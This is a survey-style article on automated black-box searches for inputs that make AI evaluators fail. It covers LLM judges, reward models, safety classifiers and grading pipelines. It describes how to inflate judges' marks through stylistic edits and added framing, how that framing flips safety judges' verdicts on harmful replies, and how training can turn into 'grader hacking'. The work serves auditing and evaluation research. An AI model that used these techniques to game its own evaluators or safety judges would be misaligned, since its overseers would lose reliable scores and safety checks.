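# Automated search for inputs that make black-box AI evaluators fail

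## What evaluators do and how a failure search works

An AI evaluator takes an input and returns a judgment, such as a score, a label or a preference between two answers. Evaluators now do much of the marking, filtering and ranking that people used to do, and a good part of what they mark is the output of other AI systems. A failure search is an automated search for the mistakes evaluators make. A program submits an input, reads the judgment, and uses it to choose the next input. The program has black-box access if it can only submit inputs and read judgments, and can't see the model's weights (the learned numbers inside it).

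The idea of searching for inputs that fool a classifier is older than language models. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that some inputs fooled the simple classifiers in spam filters. A spam filter judges one message at a time, but a modern evaluator may supply the training signal for another model, in which case a blind spot can affect whatever that model later writes.

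### Kinds of evaluator, and their two errors

An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers. A typical job is marking schoolwork, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which studies judges that score a student's solution to a maths problem against a reference answer and a rubric, with partial credit. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) write such a judge as a function R = P(X, C), where X is the set of samples to grade and C is the context, which includes the instructions, the criteria and any worked examples. With one sample in X, the judge works pointwise and returns an absolute assessment. With two, it works pairwise and returns a preference, and with more than two it returns a ranking.

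A reward model gives an answer a numerical score, which developers use as the training signal for another model. Its everyday use is reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a chatbot's developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeStealer*, give the common training objective. For a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻, training minimises the average of

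−log σ( R(q, a⁺) − R(q, a⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer's score climbs above the other's. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a reward of 3.2 is neither right nor wrong taken alone. What such a model can get wrong is the order of two answers. It also, as Sun and colleagues point out, usually offers no explanation, and its criteria come from its training data, whereas a prompted judge takes its criteria from the prompt.

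A safety classifier labels text as allowed or not allowed under a policy. A familiar example is the guardrail that checks a chatbot's incoming or outgoing messages.

A pipeline is an evaluator built from several stages. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a grading service that the company is retiring, gives an ordinary example in which a developer trains a model to output a person's name and email address. One stage compares the name loosely to allow for misspellings, another requires an exact match on the email, and a formula averages the two scores, so an answer with the wrong email cannot score above 0.5. A stage can also be a piece of Python code or a language model that returns a number.

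All of these evaluators can accept bad work or reject good work. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) reports a judge that was too generous. When it and professional patent attorneys scored the same patent drafts, it rated the quality of the figures 2.61 points higher than they did. Pipelines can easily be too harsh. In OpenAI's service, even a good answer scores 0 if the model grader replies with anything other than a number or the Python grading code crashes. In pairwise judging the two errors are the same, since preferring the worse answer means rejecting the better one.

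### Why there is no gradient to follow

A searcher with full access to a neural network would normally compute its gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output fastest. The searcher adjusts the input slightly in that direction and repeats. Several properties of evaluators hinder this method.

The plainest obstacle to using gradients is that the evaluator sits behind an API, an interface that lets outsiders send inputs and receive results without access to the model itself. Kleinkop (2026), in *PromptOps*, works without parameters, gradients or token probabilities because many judges in use return only their outputs. Sampling is another obstacle, because a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, and an ordinary derivative does not pass through a random draw. Rounding also removes useful gradients. If some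 internal quantity moves from 6.1 to 6.4 and the judge prints whole numbers, the output stays at 6. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Finally, a pipeline may pass the result through ordinary code, such as a test for whether two strings match, which has no useful slope either.

Owning the model removes only the API problem. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) counts a system as a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A developer testing an in-house pipeline may well therefore use the same methods as an outsider.

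### Scores, labels and free text

The difficulty of the search depends heavily on what the evaluator returns. The literature on fooling classifiers distinguishes access to scores, meaning the model's numerical confidence in each category, from access to the final label alone. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treated the label-only case as a separate category because real applications rarely expose confidence scores. A searcher who sees scores can tell which changes helped slightly, while one who sees only labels gets the same label from nearly every query near the starting point.

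Estimates of how many queries an attack needs vary. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks often take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while NIST reports that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Both figures come from work on classifiers, and neither is an estimate of the queries needed to fool a language-model judge.

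Judges fit this division awkwardly. A mark from 1 to 9 is called a score, but it is far coarser than a confidence value with several decimal places and behaves more like nine labels in a known order. It provides much more information than pass or fail, but much less than score-based methods were designed to use.

Language models can also return free text, so a judge can give reasons along with its score. *Feedback Descent* (2025) improves a text by repeatedly comparing a new candidate with the best so far. For each comparison, the evaluator returns a pair (p, r), where p is 1 if the new candidate wins and 0 if not, and r is a written explanation of why the winner is better. Agrawal, Lee and colleagues' *optimize_anything* (2026) improves prompts, code and other texts by showing a language model the score along with diagnostic feedback. It converged 4 to 6 times faster with this feedback than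 with the score alone.

That result comes from prompt optimisation, a geometric packing puzzle and code for graphics processors, not from searches for failures. The feedback in those tasks can include error messages, which show what actually went wrong, whereas a judge's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its mark. So free text probably helps a failure search too, but we can't assume the gain would be the same size.

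### The search loop

Whatever the method, the procedure has the same skeleton.

1. Propose an input x from the set X of permitted inputs.
2. Submit x to the evaluator and read the verdict.
3. Compare the verdict with a reference verdict, the one taken as correct, which may come from people, a stronger model, a rule or the way the input was built.
4. Add the result to the record and use the record to decide what to propose next.
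5. Repeat until the query budget B, the number of permitted calls to the evaluator, runs out.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, give the general form of the problem, which is to find

x* = argmax f(x), over all x in X

when f can be evaluated but neither its formula nor its gradient is available. After t − 1 queries the searcher holds a history of inputs and results, picks the next input x_t from it, observes f(x_t), and extends the history. Search methods differ almost entirely in how they pick x_t. Random search ignores the history. Evolutionary methods alter and recombine the inputs that did best, and others fit a cheap model to the history and query where that model looks promising.

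For a failure search, f should measure how wrong the verdict is. If J(x) is the judge's score and r(x) is the reference score, then f(x) = J(x) − r(x) targets undeserved praise, r(x) − J(x) targets undeserved criticism, and the absolute difference targets both. A search that maximises J(x) alone may just produce better answers. But if every permitted change leaves the deserved score the same, r is constant, and raising J raises J(x) − r(x) by the same amount.

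Corso and colleagues set up the problem the other way round. They minimise a function and count a failure wherever its value drops below a threshold, but the function plays the same role. For collision avoidance, a common choice is the distance by which two vehicles miss each other, so a near miss counts as progress. When failures are rare, a search without a graded measure like this has almost nothing to guide it.

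The comparison in step 3 is easy to skip, but without it a search can waste its effort on false failures. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) ran 1,836 altered prompts through two language models, looking for cases where a model that had refused a request now complied. Automatic classifiers flagged 312 such cases, but human checkers confirmed only 19 of them (6.1 per cent). Some of the rest may have been classifier errors, but the checkers also rejected cases where the alteration had changed what the prompt was asking for.

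The permitted set X needs to be chosen as carefully as f, because a narrower X makes failures harder to find but easier to interpret. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) let the searcher insert anything anywhere in the answer being judged. The searcher may not change the judge's instructions or internal parameters, and when the judge compares two answers, the searcher does not see the other answer.

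### Three questions a search can answer

Corso and colleagues separate three tasks that people tend to treat as one. Their survey covers physical systems controlled by software, mainly vehicles and aircraft. A typical requirement is that two aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The inputs are disturbances in the environment, and the model p(x) gives the probability of each one.

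Falsification means finding any x that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure most likely to occur in practice, which is the failing x with the largest p(x). Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system fails when x is drawn from p, which is the expected value of a quantity equal to 1 on a failure and 0 otherwise.

The same division applies to evaluators with little change. The evaluator takes the place of the aircraft, the submitted text takes the place of the disturbance, and p(x) describes the texts the evaluator meets in ordinary use. Some of these authors have since extended the framework. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues list finance and healthcare among its settings in *Algorithms for Validation*. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) draws the same distinction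 for language models under repeated prompting, and argues that the critical question for deployment is how often a failure occurs, not whether it can.

Two things change with evaluators. First, we can tell whether an aircraft failed by measuring its separation in feet, but to tell whether an evaluator marked an essay wrongly, we need a reference verdict, which somebody may dispute. Second, nobody has a trustworthy formula for p(x), the probability of a given piece of text. This is a bigger problem for the search for the most likely failure, which has to compare values of p(x), than for estimation, which needs only a sample of real inputs from the evaluator's logs.

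Most of the work on judges attempts falsification, which means searching for inputs that make the evaluator fail. One confirmed failure proves that the evaluator can fail, but a search that finds none proves little, because ruling out every failure of a black box could take a prohibitive or even infinite number of queries. The hit rate of a search also doesn't estimate the evaluator's failure probability, because a good search favors inputs that are likely to cause failures.

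### Who runs these searches

Developers and independent researchers run failure searches as audits. Li and colleagues tested Alibaba's commercial judging platform through its public API. Conventional attacks failed, but combining automatically optimised answers with long added endings changed the platform's verdicts. The researchers reported this to the platform's team.

Other people search for failures to get a higher score. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, name chatbot leaderboards and automated peer review as places where people could benefit from inflated marks. In their peer-review test, rewording alone raised the average mark given by one reviewing model, DeepSeek-R1, from 5.67 to 7.63. Attackers outside the laboratory can be much less methodical. NIST describes a study in which researchers went through 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing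 pages (fake sites that collect passwords) had marked uncertain. They found 100 adversarial samples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring rather than by optimisation.

Training a model also runs a failure search, even if nobody intends it. The model produces answers, the evaluator scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is the loop above with a very large budget and no step 3. OpenAI's guide calls the result grader hacking, and its symptom is high scores from the model grader but low scores from human experts. The guide also advises developers to use a smooth score instead of a pass or fail, because it gives the optimiser information about which changes matter. This is good advice for training, but a smooth score helps a failure search in the same way.

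Even good-faith revision has this structure. In *Vibe Patenting*, a model revised drafts for nine inventions over several rounds. The judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 when the model revised with the judge's written feedback, and to 6.33 with generic revision and no feedback. Some of the extra 0.38 may come from better drafting and some from a closer fit to what the judge scores highly, but the judge's scores don't show how much comes from each.

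### A judge with nine marks and a searcher with 25 queries

Yang and colleagues provide an example small enough to follow by hand. A judge scores answers from 1 to 9. The searcher starts with a competent answer and has 25 queries. It can apply any of eight style changes, such as lengthening the answer or altering its tone, all meant to preserve the meaning. A helper model makes the changes.

Suppose the judge gives the original answer a 6. The searcher has the helper lengthen it, and the judge gives the longer version a 7. If the content is unchanged, the deserved mark is still 6 and f has gone from 0 to 1. The longer version joins a small pool of the best answers so far, and the next round starts from a member of that pool. Across five judges, this procedure typically added 1 to 2 points.

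A budget of 25 queries covers only a small fraction of the possible edits. Trying each of the 8 changes once takes 8 queries, and there are 64 ways to apply two changes in a row and 512 ways to apply three, so the searcher has to guess which are worth trying. Whole-number marks make guessing harder because an edit that leaves the mark at 6 may have done nothing or may have fallen just short of a 7. If the searcher also submits every input twice to check that the judge gives the same mark, 25 queries cover only 12 inputs.

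## Deciding whether the evaluator was wrong

A high score counts as a failure only when a reference verdict shows that the answer didn't deserve it, and the reference can be wrong too. Reference errors do more damage in a search than in an ordinary test. A search that maximises J(x) − r(x), the judge's score minus the reference score, makes progress whenever it finds an answer that the judge overrates or one that the reference underrates, and you can't tell which it found from the difference alone.

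Much of the evidence on reference verdicts comes from safety testing, where researchers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful replies and an automated judge decides which replies are harmful. The attack success rate is the share of replies the judge counts as harmful. Because the judge's verdict is the reference here, studies that check such judges against people also measure how far we can trust an automated reference.

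### Labels from people

Researchers usually check all other references against human labels, but people disagree with one another. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about how two sentences relate, each labeled by 100 people, and took the majority label as correct. Everyone agreed on some questions, but on others the labels split almost evenly among the three options, so a few votes decided which answer counted as correct.

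Labels also depend on the instructions and the cutoff. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large audit of safety judges, annotators rated replies from 1 to 5 on whether the chatbot had complied with the request, and the researchers counted 3 and above as harmful. Malicious code that would never run could therefore still count as harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reports one automated judge whose scores from 1 to 5 gave an attack success rate of 4.6 per cent with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3 per cent when the researchers counted only the 5s.

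Some ground-truth labels come from a classifier rather than from people. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested safety judges on a public benchmark labelled this way. Human annotators relabelled 145 items and agreed with the benchmark on 133.

People can fall for the same tricks as the evaluator. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, put harmless framing around harmful replies, collected cases where this changed an automated judge's verdict, and gave 80 of them to two annotators. The annotators disagreed on five. A review found that all 80 replies still contained the harmful content, and that the framing had misled an annotator in two of the five disagreements.

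Cost is the main limit on human labels. A search may make thousands of queries, and nobody can label them all while it runs. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used human labels only for replies that an automated judge had already flagged, because most of the others were harmless and would have used up the labelling budget. In practice, people tend to check the finds at the end, and a cheaper method supplies the reference during the search.

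### A stronger model or a second opinion

A more capable model can substitute for a person only if it is better at the task in question, which general capability doesn't guarantee. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges on pairs of answers with a known preference. On a general set, three frontier models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) averaged 92 per cent accuracy, against 66 per cent for five small open-weight models. On a safety set, the averages were 71 and 65 per cent, so the lead shrank from 26 points to 6.

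*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) edits scientific sentences and checks whether a judge's verdict moves in the right direction. Models write and verify the edits, but people decide which direction is right. If a model decided, the test would measure only how well two models agree. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the number of human labels required by more than half.

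A second evaluator can help even if it isn't better than the first, because when two evaluators disagree, at least one of them is wrong. *What Counts as Attack Success?* ran eight evaluators on 1,040 chatbot replies, 48 of which people had labelled as harmful. All eight rejected 918 of the replies and accepted 10. They split on the remaining 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful replies. Someone who read only those 112 would read about a ninth of the replies and find about four-fifths of the harmful ones.

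Disagreement doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, and 73 of those 112 replies were harmless. It also misses every error the evaluators share. The published counts imply that all eight were wrong together on only one to seven replies, but most of the replies were easy, and shared errors are much more common on harder material. Disagreement is still attractive as a search signal because it takes no human time, and Adv-RM, a method for training a model to write failure inputs, builds its objective from the scores of two reward models.

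### Answers that are bad by construction

Sometimes the searcher can build an input whose correct verdict is known in advance, so nobody has to label it. An empty answer to an exam question deserves no marks, so any judge that awards some has failed. The same is true of a fixed reply that ignores the question. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work in which such replies won automatic leaderboards.

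*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of automated tests for LLM judges, builds subtler cases. It rewrites a response to clearly violate the rubric or to reverse the correct label, while keeping the topic and overall structure. A reliable judge should change its decision.

This approach covers only some kinds of failure. A judge that gives zero to an empty page may still overrate a fluent proof with a wrong step in the middle, which is probably the more common problem in practice. Making the bad answers more realistic brings back the labelling problem, because a model asked to insert an error may insert one that doesn't matter or fail to insert one at all.

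### Edits that should leave the verdict alone

Metamorphic testing compares the evaluator with itself. The tester edits an input in a way that should have a known effect on the verdict, usually none, and checks whether the evaluator's output follows. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 proposal by Chen, Cheung and Yiu for testing software whose correct output nobody knows. We may not know the square of some large number, but we do know that negating the number must leave the square unchanged. In general, a metamorphic relation has the form

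R_i ⇒ R_o

where R_i is a relation between two inputs and R_o the relation that must then hold between the two outputs. For a judge J and an edit T that leaves the deserved mark alone, the requirement is J(T(x)) = J(x). One relation can check any number of inputs without a single label.

A violation proves that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, but not which one. The judge may have been wrong on the original and right on the edited version. The test also misses cases where the judge gives both versions the same wrong verdict. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) and Zhou and colleagues deal with the first problem by counting only cases where the judge was right before the edit. Both also require the effect to be larger than the rate at which the judge changes its verdict when given the same input again.

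Content moderation was an early use. For *MTTM* (2023), Wang, Huang and colleagues had annotators read 2,000 messages from real platforms. The annotators marked 1,476 as toxic and 121 of those as deliberately disguised to get past moderation. The researchers derived eleven relations from the disguises. Each relation alters characters, words or whole sentences, and the software should still flag the altered text. Their program submitted toxic texts, then edited and resubmitted the ones the software flagged. With the most effective edits, Google's product missed 83.9 per cent of the edited texts, Baidu's 51 per cent and Huawei's 82.5 per cent, but some edits almost never worked. Later frameworks applied the method to images, in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023), and to sound, in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025).

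All of this depends on the edited text still being toxic. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate 1,100 edited sentences for toxicity, and the average was 4.51 out of 5. They did this partly because an earlier study had found that 44 per cent of the test cases from leading methods were false alarms, with altered meaning or broken grammar. Terragni reports a similar problem. His group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models doing ordinary language tasks, examined 937 of the violations by hand, and found that only about 62 per cent were real faults.

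Zhou and colleagues leave each reply unchanged and add a fixed piece of text before or after it, so the harmful content (or the refusal) is always preserved. They tried nine such additions on 600 replies and eight judges. Most judges' verdicts barely changed, but one addition changed 19.9 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts, compared with 0.4 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. With a different grading prompt, GPT-4o-mini's rate fell to 1.7 per cent, so a result like this applies to a model and its grading prompt together. People confirmed 90 of 100 changed verdicts as errors by the judge, and in the other ten the benchmark's label was wrong.

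Adding a sentence arguably changes the message, so Zhou and colleagues separate additions that only comment on the reply from those that also assert something new. The effect of pure commentary is harder to dispute, but it was also smaller. On GPT-4o-mini, pure commentary changed 2.1 per cent of correct verdicts, while new assertions changed 6.2 per cent.

Whether an edit is neutral depends on what the judge is grading. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) notes that formatting shouldn't affect a judge of faithfulness to a source but may well matter to a judge of professionalism. Added detail should lower a mark for concision and may raise one for coverage. In their system, a language model reads the judge's criterion and proposes suitable edits, each with its expected effect. Another model then checks every test by majority vote over three runs. It found that 81.2 per cent of the proposed edits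 suited the criterion. In 70.8 per cent of the cases built from those, the text actually contained the intended edit, and in 98.7 per cent of these the expected effect applied. Overall, 56.8 per cent passed all three steps, so without the check more than four tests in ten would have been invalid. Ludwick and Hsiao note that human annotation would be needed to estimate the checking model's own errors.

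### How many reported failures are real

Suppose an automated check decides which attempts count as failures of the evaluator. (Some confirmed finds may be real failures of the wrong kind, which is mainly a problem for pipelines.) Let π be the share of attempts that are real failures, η the chance that the check fires on a real failure, and φ the chance that it fires on anything else. Then a fraction πη of all attempts are real failures that the check catches, and a fraction (1 − π)φ are false finds. The real share of everything it reports is

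P(real | check fires) = πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ)

which is Bayes' rule. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, apply it to automated attacks on AI systems, with π = 5 per cent, η = 90 per cent and φ = 30 per cent. The last two are their rough figures for checks that look for telltale phrases. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are real failures and the check catches 45. It also fires on 285 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 330 reports are real, or about 14 per cent.

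A second check can re-examine those 330. If it has the same error rates as the first check and the two checks' errors are independent, it keeps 90 per cent of the 45 and 30 per cent of the 285. Some numbers in the table aren't whole because they are expected values.

| Stage | Real failures | False finds | Real share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one check | 45 | 285 | 14% |
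| After a second, independent check | 40.5 | 85.5 | 32% |
| After a second check that copies the first half the time | 42.75 | 185.25 | 19% |

Each check that a find passes multiplies the odds that it is real by the likelihood ratio η/φ, which here is 3. The odds start at 1 to 19, rise to 3 to 19 after one check, and reach 9 to 19 after two. For someone who wants a clean list of failures, false alarms matter far more than misses. Lowering φ from 30 to 10 per cent in a single check would raise the ratio to 9, matching the effect of two checks without losing the additional real failures that a second check would miss. Raising η from 90 to 100 per cent would only increase the real share after one check from 14 to 15 per cent.

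The last row of the table shows the effect of correlation if the second check repeats the first one's verdict half the time and otherwise judges independently. Every input it sees has already passed the first check, so repeating the verdict always means passing the input. The second check therefore keeps 65 per cent of the false finds instead of 30, and the share of finds that are real rises to only 19 per cent. If it always repeated the first verdict, that share would stay at 14 per cent. Noumi and colleagues conclude that the second check should come from a different provider, use different evidence or apply a fixed rule, and that two prompts to the same model don't count as two checks.

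They also warn against recording an attempt as a non-failure when the check couldn't evaluate it, for example because a provider blocked the reply or the call crashed. These cases may be especially common among real successes, in which case counting them as non-failures hides the most serious finds. Adding a third verdict, "could not score", avoids this.

### Why extra judges add so little

Independent errors are hard to come by. Hossain and colleagues convert the correlation among n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones,

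n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Its correlation was 0.21, which makes it worth about 3.5 independent judges. For GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the correlation was 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. Choosing different companies didn't help much, since frontier models from different providers were about as correlated as those from the same one. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six frontier models did help, and raised the equivalent number from 1.9 to 3.8.

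Kohli found much the same with nine judges from seven model families, which were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time. Questions that also divided the human annotators may account for some of the shortfall, but Kohli estimates that shared difficulty explains only a small part of it.

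*A Coin Flip for Safety* comes close to measuring what a second judge adds during a search. It describes three distribution shifts, which are ways the replies a judge evaluates in attack research differ from the replies its developers tested it on.

- Attack shift: attack prompts can produce distorted, unusual text.
- Model shift: each chatbot has its own way of writing, and a judge tested on one may do worse on another.
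- Data shift: some harms are harder to recognise than others, and subtle propaganda may be harder than explicit violence.

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, and ran five attack methods against four open-weight chatbots. They collected 6,642 human labels and compared them with the verdicts of four published judges. For the main test they balanced the sample so that half the replies were harmful and guessing would score 50 per cent, and many of the results were close to that. When the researchers sent the harmful requests without disguise, HarmBench's own classifier scored from 45 per cent on replies from Llama-3.1-8B to 58 per cent on replies from Gemma-27B. Changing the threshold for calling a reply harmful didn't solve the problem. One judge scored a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B higher than a harmless one only 48 to 64 per cent of the time,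 depending on the attack.

The sample contained only replies that StrongREJECT, another automated judge, had already flagged, so it lacked most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. These figures therefore don't show that safety judges are guessing in general. Llama Guard 3, one of the four judges, did far better in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), where it agreed with the human consensus on 94.8 per cent of 97 replies.

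But a second check works under these conditions, because it receives only what the first check has flagged. On a balanced sample, 50 per cent accuracy means that a judge flags harmless replies as often as harmful ones. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so adding it to StrongREJECT would achieve nothing. The study also tested whether the judges make the same mistakes, by measuring each judge's accuracy on replies that all the others had got wrong. If errors were independent, accuracy would stay the same, but it fell from 51–59 per cent to 17–30 per cent.

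Optimising for longer didn't help either. As the attacks progressed, people saw roughly the same level of harm in the flagged replies, and the judges found later replies no easier to classify. The filter may explain some of this, since the early replies in the sample had also got past StrongREJECT. The researchers suggest that the attacks mostly stop a chatbot from refusing and do little to make its replies more harmful once it complies. So in a failure search, a failure found in the thousandth round is not necessarily more genuine than one found in the tenth.

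A long search also gives a faulty judge more chances to flag a harmless reply by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 independent harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of each request, is especially prone to this error. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

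### Four judges and 596 labelled replies

Gao's June 2026 audit used a sample that no automated judge had filtered in this way. The sample was 596 chatbot replies from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labeled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. Gao tested one dedicated safety classifier and three general chat models prompted to act as judges. Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The last column below is recall divided by precision, scaled to show how many replies a judge flags for every 100 that are harmful.

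| Judge | Precision | Recall | Flagged per 100 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 117 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 7 |

Depending on the judge, the reported success rate for the same replies would range from 17 per cent too high to 93 per cent too low. Gao recommends multiplying a reported rate by the judge's precision, which removes the false alarms. That works well enough for the classifier, but it further lowers the other three estimates, which are already too low because their judges' main error is missing harmful replies.

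The two kinds of judge also differed in how often harmless framing around unchanged harmful text changed their verdicts. Gao tried several kinds of framing on each harmful reply that a judge had caught. At least one kind changed the verdict in 57 to 100 per cent of cases for the prompted models, but in only 3.4 per cent for the classifier. However, an attack that used the classifier's internal weights, which a black-box searcher doesn't have, changed 21 of 30 verdicts.

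The gap between the two kinds of judge may be smaller with better models. The three prompted judges are small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, which may explain some of the low recall. Two of the framing results also rest on few cases, because Qwen2.5-7B had caught only 47 harmful replies and Qwen2.5-3B only 16. Zhou and colleagues saw much lower rates with mostly larger judges.

### High agreement and a kappa near zero

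When no human labels are available, researchers often report how well their judges agree. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Its system rewrites a prompt until a small chatbot, Llama 3.1 8B, gives a bad reply. Three judges from different model families then compare the reply with a written description of correct behaviour and vote pass or fail. If they split, a fourth model decides. The system confirmed a failure for all 45 starting prompts.

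Any two judges gave the same verdict 80 to 87 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was between −0.05 and −0.11. Its formula is

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected if each judge voted at random but kept its own overall pass rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

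The published values fit the 30 prompts of the project's pilot rather than the full 45. One judge passed one reply and another passed three different ones. Both voted "fail" on the other 26, so P_o = 26/30 = 0.867. By chance they would both vote "fail" with probability 0.967 × 0.9 and both vote "pass" with probability 0.033 × 0.1, which gives P_e = 0.873. The observed agreement is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.05. Voting "fail" every time would have matched the first judge on 29 of the 30 replies, more than either of the other two judges did.

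Kappa can be near zero even when the judges are good. If nearly every reply really was a failure, then "fail" was nearly always the right vote, and there are too few passes to show whether the judges can tell good replies from bad. Khandelwal suggests looking at where the judges disagreed. Of the seven disagreements, five came from prompts about following instructions and none from reasoning problems, so human checking would be most useful on the instruction prompts.

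Khandelwal deliberately chose a weak chatbot, which made failures common and therefore easy to confirm. If 90 per cent of attempts are real failures, even the poor check from the Bayes example, with its likelihood ratio of 3, is correct for 96 per cent of the failures it reports. That figure falls to about 14 per cent if only 5 per cent of attempts are real failures, which is closer to what a searcher can expect from an evaluator that usually works.

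## Evolutionary search for failures and for the patterns behind them

Once a searcher can measure how wrong a verdict is, it still has to choose which input to try next. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies, scores them and builds the next population mainly from the best. It needs only a way to rank candidates. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes an early use on text, in which a program evolved word replacements until a classifier gave the wrong label.

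### A genetic algorithm on one sentence

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, attack classifiers that label a text as positive or negative. Their program, GAversary, stores each candidate as a list of word replacements. For the original text "green grapes are very tasty", a list that changes the second word to "apples" and the fourth to "highly" produces "green apples are highly tasty".

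1. Make 60 candidates, each with up to five random replacements.
2. Submit each one and read the classifier's score for the correct label and for the wrong label. The smaller the correct label's lead, the fitter the candidate.
3. Draw pairs of parents at random, giving fitter candidates a better chance.
4. Combine each pair into a child that inherits each parent's replacements with probability one half (crossover).
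5. Replace one more random word in the child (mutation). The program lists words that fit the surrounding text and takes the one that moves the classifier furthest towards the wrong label.
6. Repeat until the classifier mislabels a candidate or the search reaches its limit. Singh and colleagues saw no improvement after 20 generations.

In the best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8 to 5.8 per cent. Another method, BAE, cut it only to 27.6 per cent, but GAversary changed almost twice as many words. GAversary also doesn't limit how much a replacement can change the meaning, so a person might also have labelled some of the altered texts differently. Swapping grapes for apples, for example, could make a correct exam answer wrong, even though it leaves a review positive.

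Searches against LLM judges usually use a language model to mutate inputs, as in the example of the judge with nine marks. A language model can reorder an argument or change the tone of a whole answer while keeping it fluent, which word replacement can't do. However, each mutation takes much more computation.

### What each method does at a local optimum

A local optimum is a candidate that no single permitted change improves, although better candidates exist further away. Random search doesn't use earlier results to choose new candidates, so it never gets stuck at a local optimum, but it also can't build on a good candidate. Hill climbing keeps one candidate and moves to a better neighbour whenever it finds one, so it stops at a local optimum. Beam search keeps several candidates at once. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a survey, notes that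 beam search with a width of one is greedy search, which takes the best change at every step. It also cites a finding that beam search succeeds often and uses relatively few queries on shorter documents.

Suppose two replacements each leave a judge's score at 6 but together raise it to 7. A hill climber that accepts only improvements rejects each one on its own. A hill climber that also accepts ties can keep one replacement and later find the other. A population may already contain one candidate with each replacement, and crossover between those two gives a child both replacements a quarter of the time. If each replacement alone lowers the score to 5, accepting ties no longer helps, and the population succeeds only if selection lets some lower-scoring candidates survive.

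Evaluators that give whole-number marks produce many ties, so it matters how a search handles them. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026), a language model writes N edits of the best program so far, all of them are run, and the best edit replaces the current program if it scores at least as well. The search keeps no population and uses no crossover. With 512 edits per round, it took 14 rounds to set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square. On another of the paper's three maths problems, no method was significantly better than the rest. Simple hill climbing probably does well here because a language model can rewrite any part of a program in one edit, which leaves few places to get stuck. But 14 rounds is about 7,200 evaluations, far more than many testers of a commercial judge can afford.

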